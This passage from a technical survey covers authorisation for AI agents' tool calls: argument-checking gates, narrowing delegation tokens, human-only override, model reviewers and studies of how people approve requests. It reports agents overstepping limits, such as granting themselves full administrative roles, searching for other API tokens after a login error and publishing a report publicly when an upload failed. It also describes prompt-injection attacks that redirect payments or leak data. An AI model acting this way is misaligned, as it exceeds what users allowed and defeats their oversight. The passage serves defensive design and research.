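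In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited specific versions of the public code for three popular agent frameworks. By default, none of them had a check that inspects each call's actual argument values before the tool acts and blocks the call if anything goes wrong.

| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the arguments have the right format | Whether the values are authorised |
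| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are authorised |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the payment key's permissions | Whether the amount, customer or payment is authorised |

Mellafe Zuvic doesn't classify these defaults as software vulnerabilities, because developers can add their own checks or require human approval. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more than the public code does. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by running a scripted agent that made forbidden calls. It also found no built-in limits in the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen.

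#### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

The missing check matters only if models make unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with injected text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which companies might choose for large volumes of routine work, had a mean attempt rate of 0.603, about 3.2 times the 0.189 rate of the 15 flagship models.

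The averages combine models with very different rates. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and some flagship models had high rates. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 0.283 to 1.000 when the injected request changed from a crude command to one that seemed part of the task.

These rates measure attempts in a sandbox, not successful attacks on real companies. Mellafe Zuvic reports no confidence intervals for the two group averages and does not establish which models companies use for such work. The results still suggest that a company that switches to a cheaper model may need stronger checks on its tools.

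#### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that decides whether each tool call may proceed. It makes the decision without a language model, in five steps:

1. It refuses any tool that is not in the operator's policy.
2. It compares each restricted argument with a list of permitted values, such as the accounts that the operator has verified for payouts.
3. For payments and refunds, it requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
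4. For actions that the operator does not want repeated by accident, it requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The key must come from the trusted application.
5. It allows the call only if all the checks pass, and treats any error as a refusal.

The policy must not contain anything from a model's output, even if somebody prepared it in advance. Otherwise, injected text that changed the payout account in a call could also add that account to the permitted list.

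In the main demonstration, a scripted model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system. ScopeGate blocked the same call at the second step because the account was not on the verified list.

| Test | Unauthorised calls | Allowed by ScopeGate |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to bypass the checks | 48 | 0 |
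| Model that adapted its attacks to ScopeGate's refusals, over 40 rounds | 29 | 0 |
| Payment agent using Latam-GPT | 10 | 0 |
| Payment agents using GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini | 20 | 0 |

The prepared attempts included misspelled tool names, invisible characters and unusual numbers. They exposed a flaw in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted a payment amount of "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Even a short program that does not rely on a model can contain such mistakes.

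The zeros for the payment agents are less informative because the attacker's account was not on the list, so a correctly written check had to refuse every request to pay it. An attacker who was also a real customer might instead seek a refund below the ceiling to an approved account. The published procedure checks each call separately, so it would also allow several payments that were each below the ceiling but together far above it.

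ScopeGate also refused none of ten legitimate calls made by two of the models. With so few calls, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the attack results apply only to the attacks tested and that ScopeGate limits the damage from injection but does not prevent injection itself.

### Values that depend on the user's request

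A fixed list suits a merchant with one payout account, but it doesn't work well for a personal assistant that pays whoever the user names. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) addresses this by checking where a value came from. If the user asks the agent to pay someone by name, the name comes from a trusted source and may appear in the payment. If the name appears only in a document the agent has read, AGENTCAP refuses the payment.

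An approved call receives a signed token for that action. In the researchers' banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call, and the agent must have permission to check the balance first.

AGENTCAP was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with 949 attacked cases. Attacks on an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33.2% of cases without AGENTCAP and in none with it. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only changed the agent's written answer, which AGENTCAP does not check. Others used arguments or sources that the policy did not restrict.

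These are good results, but the researchers wrote the policies after reading the descriptions of the test tasks, whereas a developer has to write them before seeing users' requests. The attacks also did not adapt to the defence.

*ToolFence* (2026) writes the rules for each task automatically. A separate model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside content, and limits the arguments and the number of calls. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy would exclude this design. This isolation protects the rule-writing model from a poisoned web page, but it would not help if the user had pasted in the attacker's prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. AGENTCAP has the same weakness because it also trusts values in the user's request.

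### Tokens that only narrow

An agent may give part of its work to another agent. If the coding agent asks a second agent to run the tests and passes on its full GitHub token, an attacker who plants text in a test file can misuse any access the token grants. Limits on the first agent do not help if they don't also apply to the second agent's use of the token.

One solution is a token that can lose authority but never gain it when it passes between agents. If *A*ᵢ is the set of actions permitted after handover *i*, then

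*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *A*ₙ.

A hijacked agent at any point in the chain can use or pass on only what it received. In AGENTCAP, a new token keeps the old one's action and resource, cannot allow more calls or last longer, and must permit fewer further handovers.

Ordinary OAuth tokens do not let an agent do this alone, because only the server that issues them can narrow their scope, as *AIP* (2026) explains. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let whoever holds the token add restrictions. The service starts with a secret key *K* and computes a signature on the token's identifier:

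*σ*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier).

HMAC is a standard function that computes a signature from a secret key and a message. To add restriction *c*ᵢ, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

*σ*ᵢ = HMAC(*σ*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

The holder passes on the restrictions and only the latest signature. The recipient can add another restriction, but cannot remove one without the earlier signature, which it never receives. The service knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check that every restriction is still there.

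A signature does not provide this protection if all the agents share the signing key. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a valid signature then proves only that somebody with the key produced the message. An agent in the middle of the chain could have widened the permission and signed it again.

#### A test of a delegation broker

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a new token at every handover. Each token is short-lived, permits no more than the previous one and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker checks the token before every tool call.

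The researchers compared this with the common practice of giving every agent the same bearer credential. They generated 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, and measured how many of those actions a hijacked sub-agent could take. It could take all 8,100 with the shared credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token, and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

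The contrast between 1.5 and 8,100 follows from the simulation's design, since 1.5 was the average size of the delegated tasks and 8,100 was the size of the environment. More generally, adding tools to the environment does not give a hijacked sub-agent more power unless somebody delegates those tools to it. The broker cannot prevent misuse of the few actions the sub-agent does have. One test also confirmed that an attacker who could impersonate the sub-agent's machine could use the sub-agent's stolen token.

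Dantuluri and Sundi did not test the broker with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

### What narrow rules cost

Someone has to write each rule and update it when the service or the agent's work changes. NVIDIA recommends starting in an audit mode, in which the proxy records violations but still forwards the requests, and switching to enforcement once the rules match normal use. This helps developers find mistakes in the rules before those mistakes block any work. However, audit mode is the default, so the rules block nothing if a developer forgets to switch to enforcement.

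Rules that are too narrow block legitimate work. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Progent, which checks tool calls against rules written by a language model. They ran part of AgentDojo three times, using Qwen2.5 7B both as the agent and to write the rules.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent | User tasks completed under attack without Progent | With Progent |
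|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the workspace tasks (email and calendars), no attack had succeeded even without Progent, so it halved the agent's usefulness for no measured gain in security. The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls.

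A small model may write poor rules, but task completion still fell with a larger one. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison using GPT-4o, the agent completed about 81% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 78% with AGENTCAP and 68% with Progent. They attribute much of Progent's drop to rules that allowed only the argument values its model had expected.

A wrongful refusal can also have lasting effects. AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after a refusal. The published banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. By AGENTCAP's formulas, one wrongful refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could send money again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the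 attacks a system prevents.

For some tasks, nobody can list the proper actions beforehand. *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Some of the outside text contains instructions that the agent should follow. For example, a project's README may explain how to run the tests, so a rule to ignore every instruction in a README would prevent a coding agent from doing its job.

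Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The sender is supposed to choose the time and place, so the agent has to act on a stranger's text. A rule can restrict the agent to creating one calendar entry, but it cannot restrict the agent to meetings the user would want.

An attacker could try to stay within such rules. Narisetty and colleagues also tested an attack that disguised a forbidden action as an approved step, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time against Progent. But they did not test attacks that used only authorised actions, which they identify as the next thing to study. If a task turns out to need an action outside the rules, the agent must stop or get someone to widen them.

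## Why only a human should be able to widen the binding

Suppose the developer's agent traces the bug in example/parser to a second repository, example/lexer. The agent's binding covers only the first, so the broker blocks it from writing to the second. The agent may be right that the fix belongs there, but an agent that had read a poisoned README could send an identical request for access with an equally convincing reason, and the broker could not distinguish the two. Someone who knows what the developer wants has to decide, and the attacker must not be able to make that decision through the agent.

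### The argument

The case for human-only override starts from two premises:

1. Injected text may cause the agent to do anything the agent can do.
2. If the agent can widen a binding, or produce whatever the broker accepts as approval, injected text may cause it to do that too.

It follows that the power to widen must lie where the agent cannot exercise it. If *R* is the set of changes the agent can bring about through its tools, and *W* is the set of changes that widen a binding, a safe design needs

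*R* ∩ *W* = ∅.

Premise 1 concerns the worst case. Most injections now fail against the best models, which is one reason to let a very resistant model control its own binding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains some of the best evidence for this. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where automated checks screen what the agent reads and does. Without those checks, an average of 0.09% succeeded.

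But as with Opus 5's clean browser results, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4% at 95% confidence, counting the 72 scenarios rather than the 720 attempts. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

Accepting the remaining risk of injection is also a bad idea where the binding is concerned. An injection that widens the binding removes the limit on every later request, whereas one that misuses a permitted action has to work again for the next misuse.

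Premise 2 is close to a definition, but developers can easily misjudge what their agent can do. An agent can widen its binding if the rules are in a project file it can edit, or if the broker's administrative command accepts the login already on the developer's computer. It can approve its own request if the approval is a button on a web page and the agent operates the browser, or if the confirmation code arrives in an inbox it reads.

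Agents sometimes seek more access than they need even when no attacker is involved. In one internal case that Anthropic describes, a user asked for read-only billing access to be set up, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. These agents were trying to finish their tasks, and they would have had the same reason to widen a binding that got in their way.

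The argument so far shows only that the agent should not widen the binding. The binding could still have no override, or a second program could grant exceptions. The case for having a human decide is that whether an exception is legitimate depends on what the user wants, and in a case nobody foresaw, the user has not yet told any program what that is. Asking the user is the most direct way to find out, although the user may answer carelessly.

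The argument applies only to widening. An agent can safely narrow its own binding, because the worst an attacker could do with that power is stop the agent from working.

### What the override requires

A button marked "approve" is not enough. The agent must be unable to press it, and the person who presses it must know what it will permit. The override needs seven features:

| Requirement | What fails without it |
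|---|---|
| A separate channel | The agent can approve its own request |
| An authenticated person | Anyone who reaches the channel can approve, including the attacker |
| The exact request, shown from the broker's own record | The person judges a description that the attacker may have influenced |
| An approval tied to that request | An approval for a harmless request can authorise a harmful one |
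| Single use or expiry | One exception becomes a permanently wider binding |
| Refusal by default | An unanswered question or a software fault lets the request through |
| A log | Nobody can find a bad approval or work out what it allowed |

A separate channel does not by itself authenticate the person who approves a request. If the request appears on a shared office screen where anyone can accept it, the broker cannot verify who did. If the developer instead types a password into a window that the agent controls, the broker may be able to verify the password, but the agent could capture and reuse it.

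In the example, the broker should show the developer something like "write to the fix-bug branch of example/lexer, using your GitHub token, once, within ten minutes", along with the proposed code change. It should take these details from the request it is holding rather than from the agent's description. The agent might describe the request as "access needed to finish your bug fix", which would be equally true of a request to overwrite the main branch. The broker can also show the agent's reason if it labels it as the agent's.

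The developer should be able to approve this one write without adding example/lexer to the binding. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes a system without this option. NemoClaw runs agents in a sandbox and blocks connections to unlisted destinations until an operator approves them. Approval adds the destination to the sandbox's policy, where it remains through restarts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends operator approval for one-off requests, but approving a single download also lets the agent send anything to that destination later.

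### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

Yu and colleagues designed the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) to meet most of these requirements with cryptography. The user approves operations with a passkey, a cryptographic login kept in a phone, computer or hardware key, which typically requires a fingerprint or PIN. The agent never receives the secret needed for an operation. A custodian, a kind of credential broker, stores the user's secrets in encrypted form.

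A single operation goes through these steps:

1. The agent makes its usual request, with a placeholder for the secret.
2. Software outside the agent turns the request into a standard description, *o*. This specifies the credential, the action, every detail that affects what the credential will authorise, an expiry time and a number of uses.
3. The custodian generates a random value, *r*, which works once and lasts for minutes. It sends *o* and *r* to the user's device.
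4. The device displays *o*. If the user approves, the passkey signs a value *β* computed from both *o* and *r*.
5. During the same approval, the passkey also produces the material for a key that unlocks the custodian's store. The device sends this key and the signature to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
6. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks the expiry time, recomputes *β* from the description it received and verifies the signature.
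7. If every check passes, the custodian unlocks the secret, performs the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

The signed value is

*β* = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)).

H is a hash function, which reduces any input to a short value. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. The symbol ‖ joins the items together, and the label is fixed text that marks what the signature is for.

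Suppose the developer approves the write to example/lexer, and injected text then leads the agent to switch to a different repository. H(*o*) changes, so the signature no longer matches. If an attacker resends the old approval, the custodian rejects it because *r* has already been used.

Step 5 is unusual because SUDP's custodian cannot decrypt anything until the passkey supplies the key. An ordinary broker can use its secrets at any time, so a bug that skips the approval check lets it use them without approval. Requiring the passkey also protects the secrets if a thief copies the custodian's storage.

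The user can also sign a standing grant, which permits repeated use until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest these grants for low-risk routine tasks such as reading an inbox. The custodian must keep the unlocking key while the grant lasts, which weakens the protection from step 5.

#### What Yu and colleagues prove

They define four core properties. Together, the first three prevent misuse and the fourth prevents disclosure.

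| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation performed has an approval attributable to the user |
| Operation binding | An approval works only for the operation it describes |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can use an approval more often, or for longer, than the user allowed |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent does not obtain the secret |

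Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has all four properties against an attacker who controls the agent and the network, provided that the custodian is honest and the cryptography is sound. The attacker's chance of breaking any of the first three is at most

*N* ε_sig + ε_cr + *q*²/2^λ.

Here *N* is the number of passkeys, ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature, and ε_cr is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The last term is the risk that the custodian generates the same λ-bit random value twice in *q* requests. With a million requests and 128-bit values, this risk is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

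In the proof's model, the user approves every request. The theorem therefore guarantees that the custodian performs only what the user signed, even if the user signs everything without reading it. It does not guarantee that the user wanted any of it. Yu and colleagues list as a limitation that the custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if the device displays it correctly and the user approves it.

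The proof also depends on a secure passkey and on the software around the protocol. The description must include every detail that matters. If it omitted the branch name, for example, an attacker could choose the branch and the signature would still be valid. The user's device must also display the description completely and accurately. Malware on the device, or an agent that controls it, could show one operation while the passkey signs another, so the developer should not approve requests in a browser that the agent operates.

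As with other brokers, the service's reply may still contain sensitive data or a new token, so the user has to consider that before approving.

The researchers built a working version in which a complete call took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. But they simulated the passkey in software and left out the time a person takes to read and decide, which is likely to be the main delay. They plan to measure that time and machine-check the security analysis in future work.

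SUDP's designers also compared it with ten other designs and approaches, including ordinary bearer tokens. None of the ten fully met their definitions of operation binding or use boundedness. Those definitions are strict and the designers' own, but the comparison does show a common gap. Brokers tend to protect the secret without proving that the user approved the operation, while delegation systems often record approvals but leave the agent with a reusable token.

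#### An authoriser that is not human

SUDP does not require the approving party to be human. Yu and colleagues call it the "authorizer" because they define it by its role. It is typically a person with a personal device, but it may be another agent whose authority comes from someone else. They leave the design of suitable authenticators for such agents to future work.

The four properties would still hold if the authoriser were an agent, because they establish only who approved a request and what they approved. But if that agent reads text that an attacker can influence, an injection could get it to sign the request. To use SUDP for human-only override, a developer has to enrol only passkeys that people control.

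### Arrangements in use

Few products implement the whole list of requirements, but several already keep the power to widen away from the agent.

#### OpenAI

For OpenAI's hosted containers, an administrator sets the organisation's list of allowed domains in a dashboard. Each request to run a model can specify a shorter list. If *A* is the administrator's list and *Q* is the list in the request, then the request succeeds only if

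*Q* ⊆ *A*.

If *Q* includes even one domain outside *A*, the request fails. A developer can therefore narrow the administrator's list but cannot widen it, which also limits where the developer can bind credentials. A model running commands inside the container sets neither list.

This arrangement doesn't allow one-off exceptions. If a task needs another domain, the administrator has to change *A*, and every other developer in the organisation can then include that domain in a request. OpenAI recommends reviewing logs periodically to check that access still matches expectations.

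#### Agent Vault

Infisical's open-source Agent Vault lets an agent propose a change to the services it may use, and an administrator reviews the proposal before it takes effect. Approving a new service would open its host to later requests as well as the one that prompted the proposal, so the administrator should consider everything the credential could do on that host.

In the current commercial version, Infisical groups services into access bundles. A session gives an agent one bundle until the session expires or someone revokes it, and a revocation reaches running agents within 60 seconds by default. This limits how long a mistaken grant lasts, unless the person who creates the session sets its lifetime to "never".

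The developer can open a session and choose its bundle from the command line, so an agent that can run the same command under the developer's login could presumably choose a wider bundle. Infisical notes that Agent Vault does not sandbox the agent and recommends adding a sandbox if the agent should not reach other local resources. That sandbox should also hide the developer's Infisical login.

Infisical has a separate product for access to a company's own databases and servers. Its approval policies can either require a person's approval or approve the agent automatically, so only some of them provide human-only override.

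#### HashiCorp Vault

HashiCorp Vault is a program that stores secrets and controls who can read them. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* explains how an agent working for a user gets only the permissions that three separate controls all allow:

permitted access = *H* ∩ *C* ∩ *S*.

*H* is what the user may do. *C* is the agent's ceiling, the most it may ever do on a user's behalf. *S* is what the token for the current session allows.

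In HashiCorp's example, a developer called Danielle can read and write both repository tokens and production secrets. She wants an agent to review code, so an operator gives the agent a ceiling that permits only reading repository tokens. HashiCorp tests four requests:

| Request | Danielle's permissions | Agent's ceiling | Session token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository token | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allowed |
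| Change the repository token | Allow | Refuse | Not decisive | Refused |
| Read the production database password | Allow | Refuse | Not decisive | Refused |
| Read the repository token with a session token for another secret | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refused |

Danielle cannot raise the ceiling by approving a request, however much access she has. According to HashiCorp's *Secure agentic workflows*, someone with administrative permissions has to change it. This protects the company if an attacker persuades Danielle to approve a request, but she also has to involve an operator when her agent needs more access for a good reason. Vault's log records the user, the agent and the policies that allowed each request, which makes a bad grant easier to trace.

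HashiCorp has since made these features generally available in Vault Enterprise 2.1. By default, Vault now rejects agents' requests that lack session details, but operators can make the details optional. If a token then omits them, only *H* and *C* apply.

The ceiling controls which secrets an agent may read, not where it may send them. In the example, the agent reads the repository token as text, so injected instructions could still make the agent disclose it. A broker with domain binding would have to restrict where the token can be sent.

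The tutorial also illustrates premise 2. Its test set-up leaves the script that signs session tokens on the machine where the agent runs. An agent with a command line could therefore issue itself a token with a broader *S*, although the ceiling would still limit a token issued in the agent's name. Outside a test, the company's identity provider should sign these tokens and keep the signing key out of the agent's reach.

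### A fixed rule with no override

An attacker might exploit an override, so it may be safer not to have one. Anthropic built the first version of Claude Cowork on this principle. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

In Claude Code, by contrast, a more privileged process outside the sandbox decides, for each command, whether to enforce the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. It judged this risk acceptable for developers, who can usually read the commands. Cowork's users are office workers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to expect them to judge commands they do not understand.

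Anthropic later moved Cowork's main agent loop out of the virtual machine to make Cowork more reliable. With the loop inside, Cowork could not respond at all if the virtual machine failed to start, even to help the user fix the problem. The code that the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine, under the same file and network restrictions, and Anthropic says the change had minimal impact on security. The move therefore isn't evidence that users needed an override.

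Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine because some of them have to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as databases, and the sealed design could not support that. Administrators now decide which of these servers to enable, so people control whether the boundary opens.

A fixed rule is the better choice when the developer can list in advance what an agent should be allowed to do. An agent that posts a daily report to one channel needs no override, and without one an attacker has no approval to obtain. A fixed rule works less well for the bug in example/lexer, where the developer learns what the task requires only after the agent has started. Without an override, the developer must do the blocked work by hand or start again with a wider binding. Starting again may be riskier than a single approval, because the wider binding applies to everything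 the agent does.

"No override" means that nobody can change the rule in response to a request from a running agent. People can still change it in other ways. Cowork's users choose which folders to share, and somebody wrote the list of domains. Human-only override lets a person change the rule when a running agent asks, so a developer should include it only where the extra flexibility is worth the extra risk.

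### A second model as the judge

A second model could answer requests to widen the binding immediately and would not get tired. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to decide whether the agent's actions may proceed without asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

Some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip the review. For the others, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the tool output because injected text usually arrives there. If a web page contains an instruction to send a `.env` file to some address, the reviewer receives the command that would send secrets to an address the user did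 not mention, but not the page itself.

Having a separate model review the agent's requests is much safer than letting the agent approve its own, because the attacker has to get the agent to produce a command that also looks acceptable to a model the attacker cannot address directly. But the attacker can still influence the command. The reviewer also treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, so it would not protect an employee who pastes in an attacker's prompt.

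The review has two stages. A quick filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter blocked. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data.

| Review | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Attempts to send out data missed |
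|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The full system therefore caught about 83% of the overreaching actions. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, the reviewer treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

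An override has to settle whether the user agrees to a particular action. The user can say so directly, while a reviewer that reads the conversation can only infer whether they would agree.

Anthropic has since improved auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked it with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the reviewer, whose miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another study, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands that researchers had planted, while human testers caught 13.6%. This seriously weakens the case for human approval, at least for the ordinary command prompts used in the study.

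Results are worse when the user's request is ambiguous. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of 128 scenarios about tasks such as deleting branches and cancelling jobs. Auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let through 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that the testers considered unauthorised. Some of the 142 never reached auto mode's reviewer, but it missed 70.3% of those that did. Another Claude model made the initial judgements about what was unauthorised, with some human checking, and the test used an older model. Still, the scenarios resemble cases where an override matters, because the user has not clearly said what the agent may do.

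Willison objected in March 2026 that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature and preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. A developer can use both a sandbox and a model reviewer. A reviewer that can only refuse actions adds protection, since its mistakes leave the binding in place. If the reviewer can also widen the binding, its mistakes permit actions that the binding would have stopped.

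Anthropic applies a similar principle to the most dangerous actions. Auto mode now has "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets outside. To go ahead, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer still has to recognise these actions, so if it misses a leak, the user is never consulted. A broker that checks each credential's destination does not depend on the reviewer recognising the leak.

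### Agents that run unattended

Under human-only override, an agent can work overnight without waiting for a person at every step, because the broker permits everything inside the binding without further approval. The person who sets up the agent can decide on wider access in advance, either by making the binding wide enough for the expected work or by signing a standing grant with an expiry time and a use limit. Infisical similarly recommends giving an unattended agent its own identity, with access only to the bundles its job needs.

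When the agent meets something unexpected, the broker should refuse and save the request for later. The agent can continue with other parts of the task or stop. Claude Code does something similar with risky actions. After its reviewer blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands decisions back to the user, or shuts the agent down if there is no user in the session.

The refusal has to cover other routes to the same result. When one of Anthropic's internal agents failed to upload a report to a company drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. An agent that cannot write to example/lexer might likewise look for another credential that allows it, so every credential within its reach needs a binding.

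SUDP lets a person approve a request from a phone while the agent runs on a distant server. The phone encrypts the approval so that only the custodian can read it, which means the agent can carry the message without learning the key inside. Since *r* lasts only minutes, a request that has waited overnight would need a new value when the user is ready to look at it.

Waiting for a human is too slow for some work. An agent that responds to server failures at night may need a powerful credential before anyone wakes up. The company can bind that credential to a few emergency operations, pay someone to be on call, or accept that some failures will last until morning. If it lets the agent widen the binding whenever the agent reports an emergency, an attacker can gain the wider access by injecting a convincing report of an emergency.

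## How well people judge requests for approval

A human-only override protects a credential only if the person rejects the requests an attacker has caused. Anthropic's usage data looks discouraging, since Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The company noticed this "approval fatigue" within weeks of launch, and says people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. It then added a sandbox where the agent could work largely without asking, which cut prompts by 84%. It does not report whether users judged the remaining prompts better.

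A high approval rate alone does not show that people approve carelessly, because most requests may be proper. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are improper, and the user approves 930. The user may have refused all 20 improper requests along with 50 proper ones, or approved all 20 and refused 70 proper ones. Anthropic's figure fits both cases. To distinguish them, researchers have to know which requests were improper, so they usually plant some.

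### A simulated day with an overreaching agent

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker prompted these seven.

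Yan compared three permission designs. In one, 34 people approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to 44 people. In the third, 35 people set rules beforehand for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing content, deleting data, and reading private information. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the system ask them at the time.

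The table gives the share of people who approved each excessive action when the assistant asked.

| Excessive action | Approval of every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
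| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the excessive ones, so they did not approve blindly but still let many excessive actions through. If 2% of an agent's requests were excessive, people with these two rates would approve 93% of all requests, the same as Anthropic's figure.

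Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight, and excluding that action lowers the rate from 40% to 32%. The results for model review are more worrying, because the model had referred every excessive action to a person, who approved nearly half of them.

#### Why user-written rules blocked less

User-written rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% when people decided on every action, even though people wrote the rules calmly and in advance. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also blocked less than model review did, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

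The main reason is that people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw. Rules allowed only 15 excessive actions to run automatically.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for broad categories, because a ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted and permission to spend would have allowed the lounge pass. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, even though none of the day's tasks required the assistant to read any. They did not know what requests were coming, and Yan suggests that people may prefer to keep their options open rather than commit to a rule.

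The reason this group approved more of what it saw is less clear. People who had forbidden a kind of action never received prompts about it, so those who did receive them may have been more permissive to begin with. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 60% of all excessive actions went ahead in this group, counting automatic decisions, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger among participants recruited earlier.

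The same thing could happen to a credential binding. If every use outside the binding prompts the user, the binding works like a rule set to "ask", and the protection depends on the user's answer.

Participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least, so their sense of control did not indicate how well they were protected. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar when 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects, partly because they ran only generic checks.

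### Showing people what a request would do

Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action, and the excessive ones were fairly easy to recognise. But an attacker can hide the harm in steps that come before the request for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note makes the agent put every individual invoice entry in a file called `report.csv` and ask permission to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the file contains what the user said not to send.

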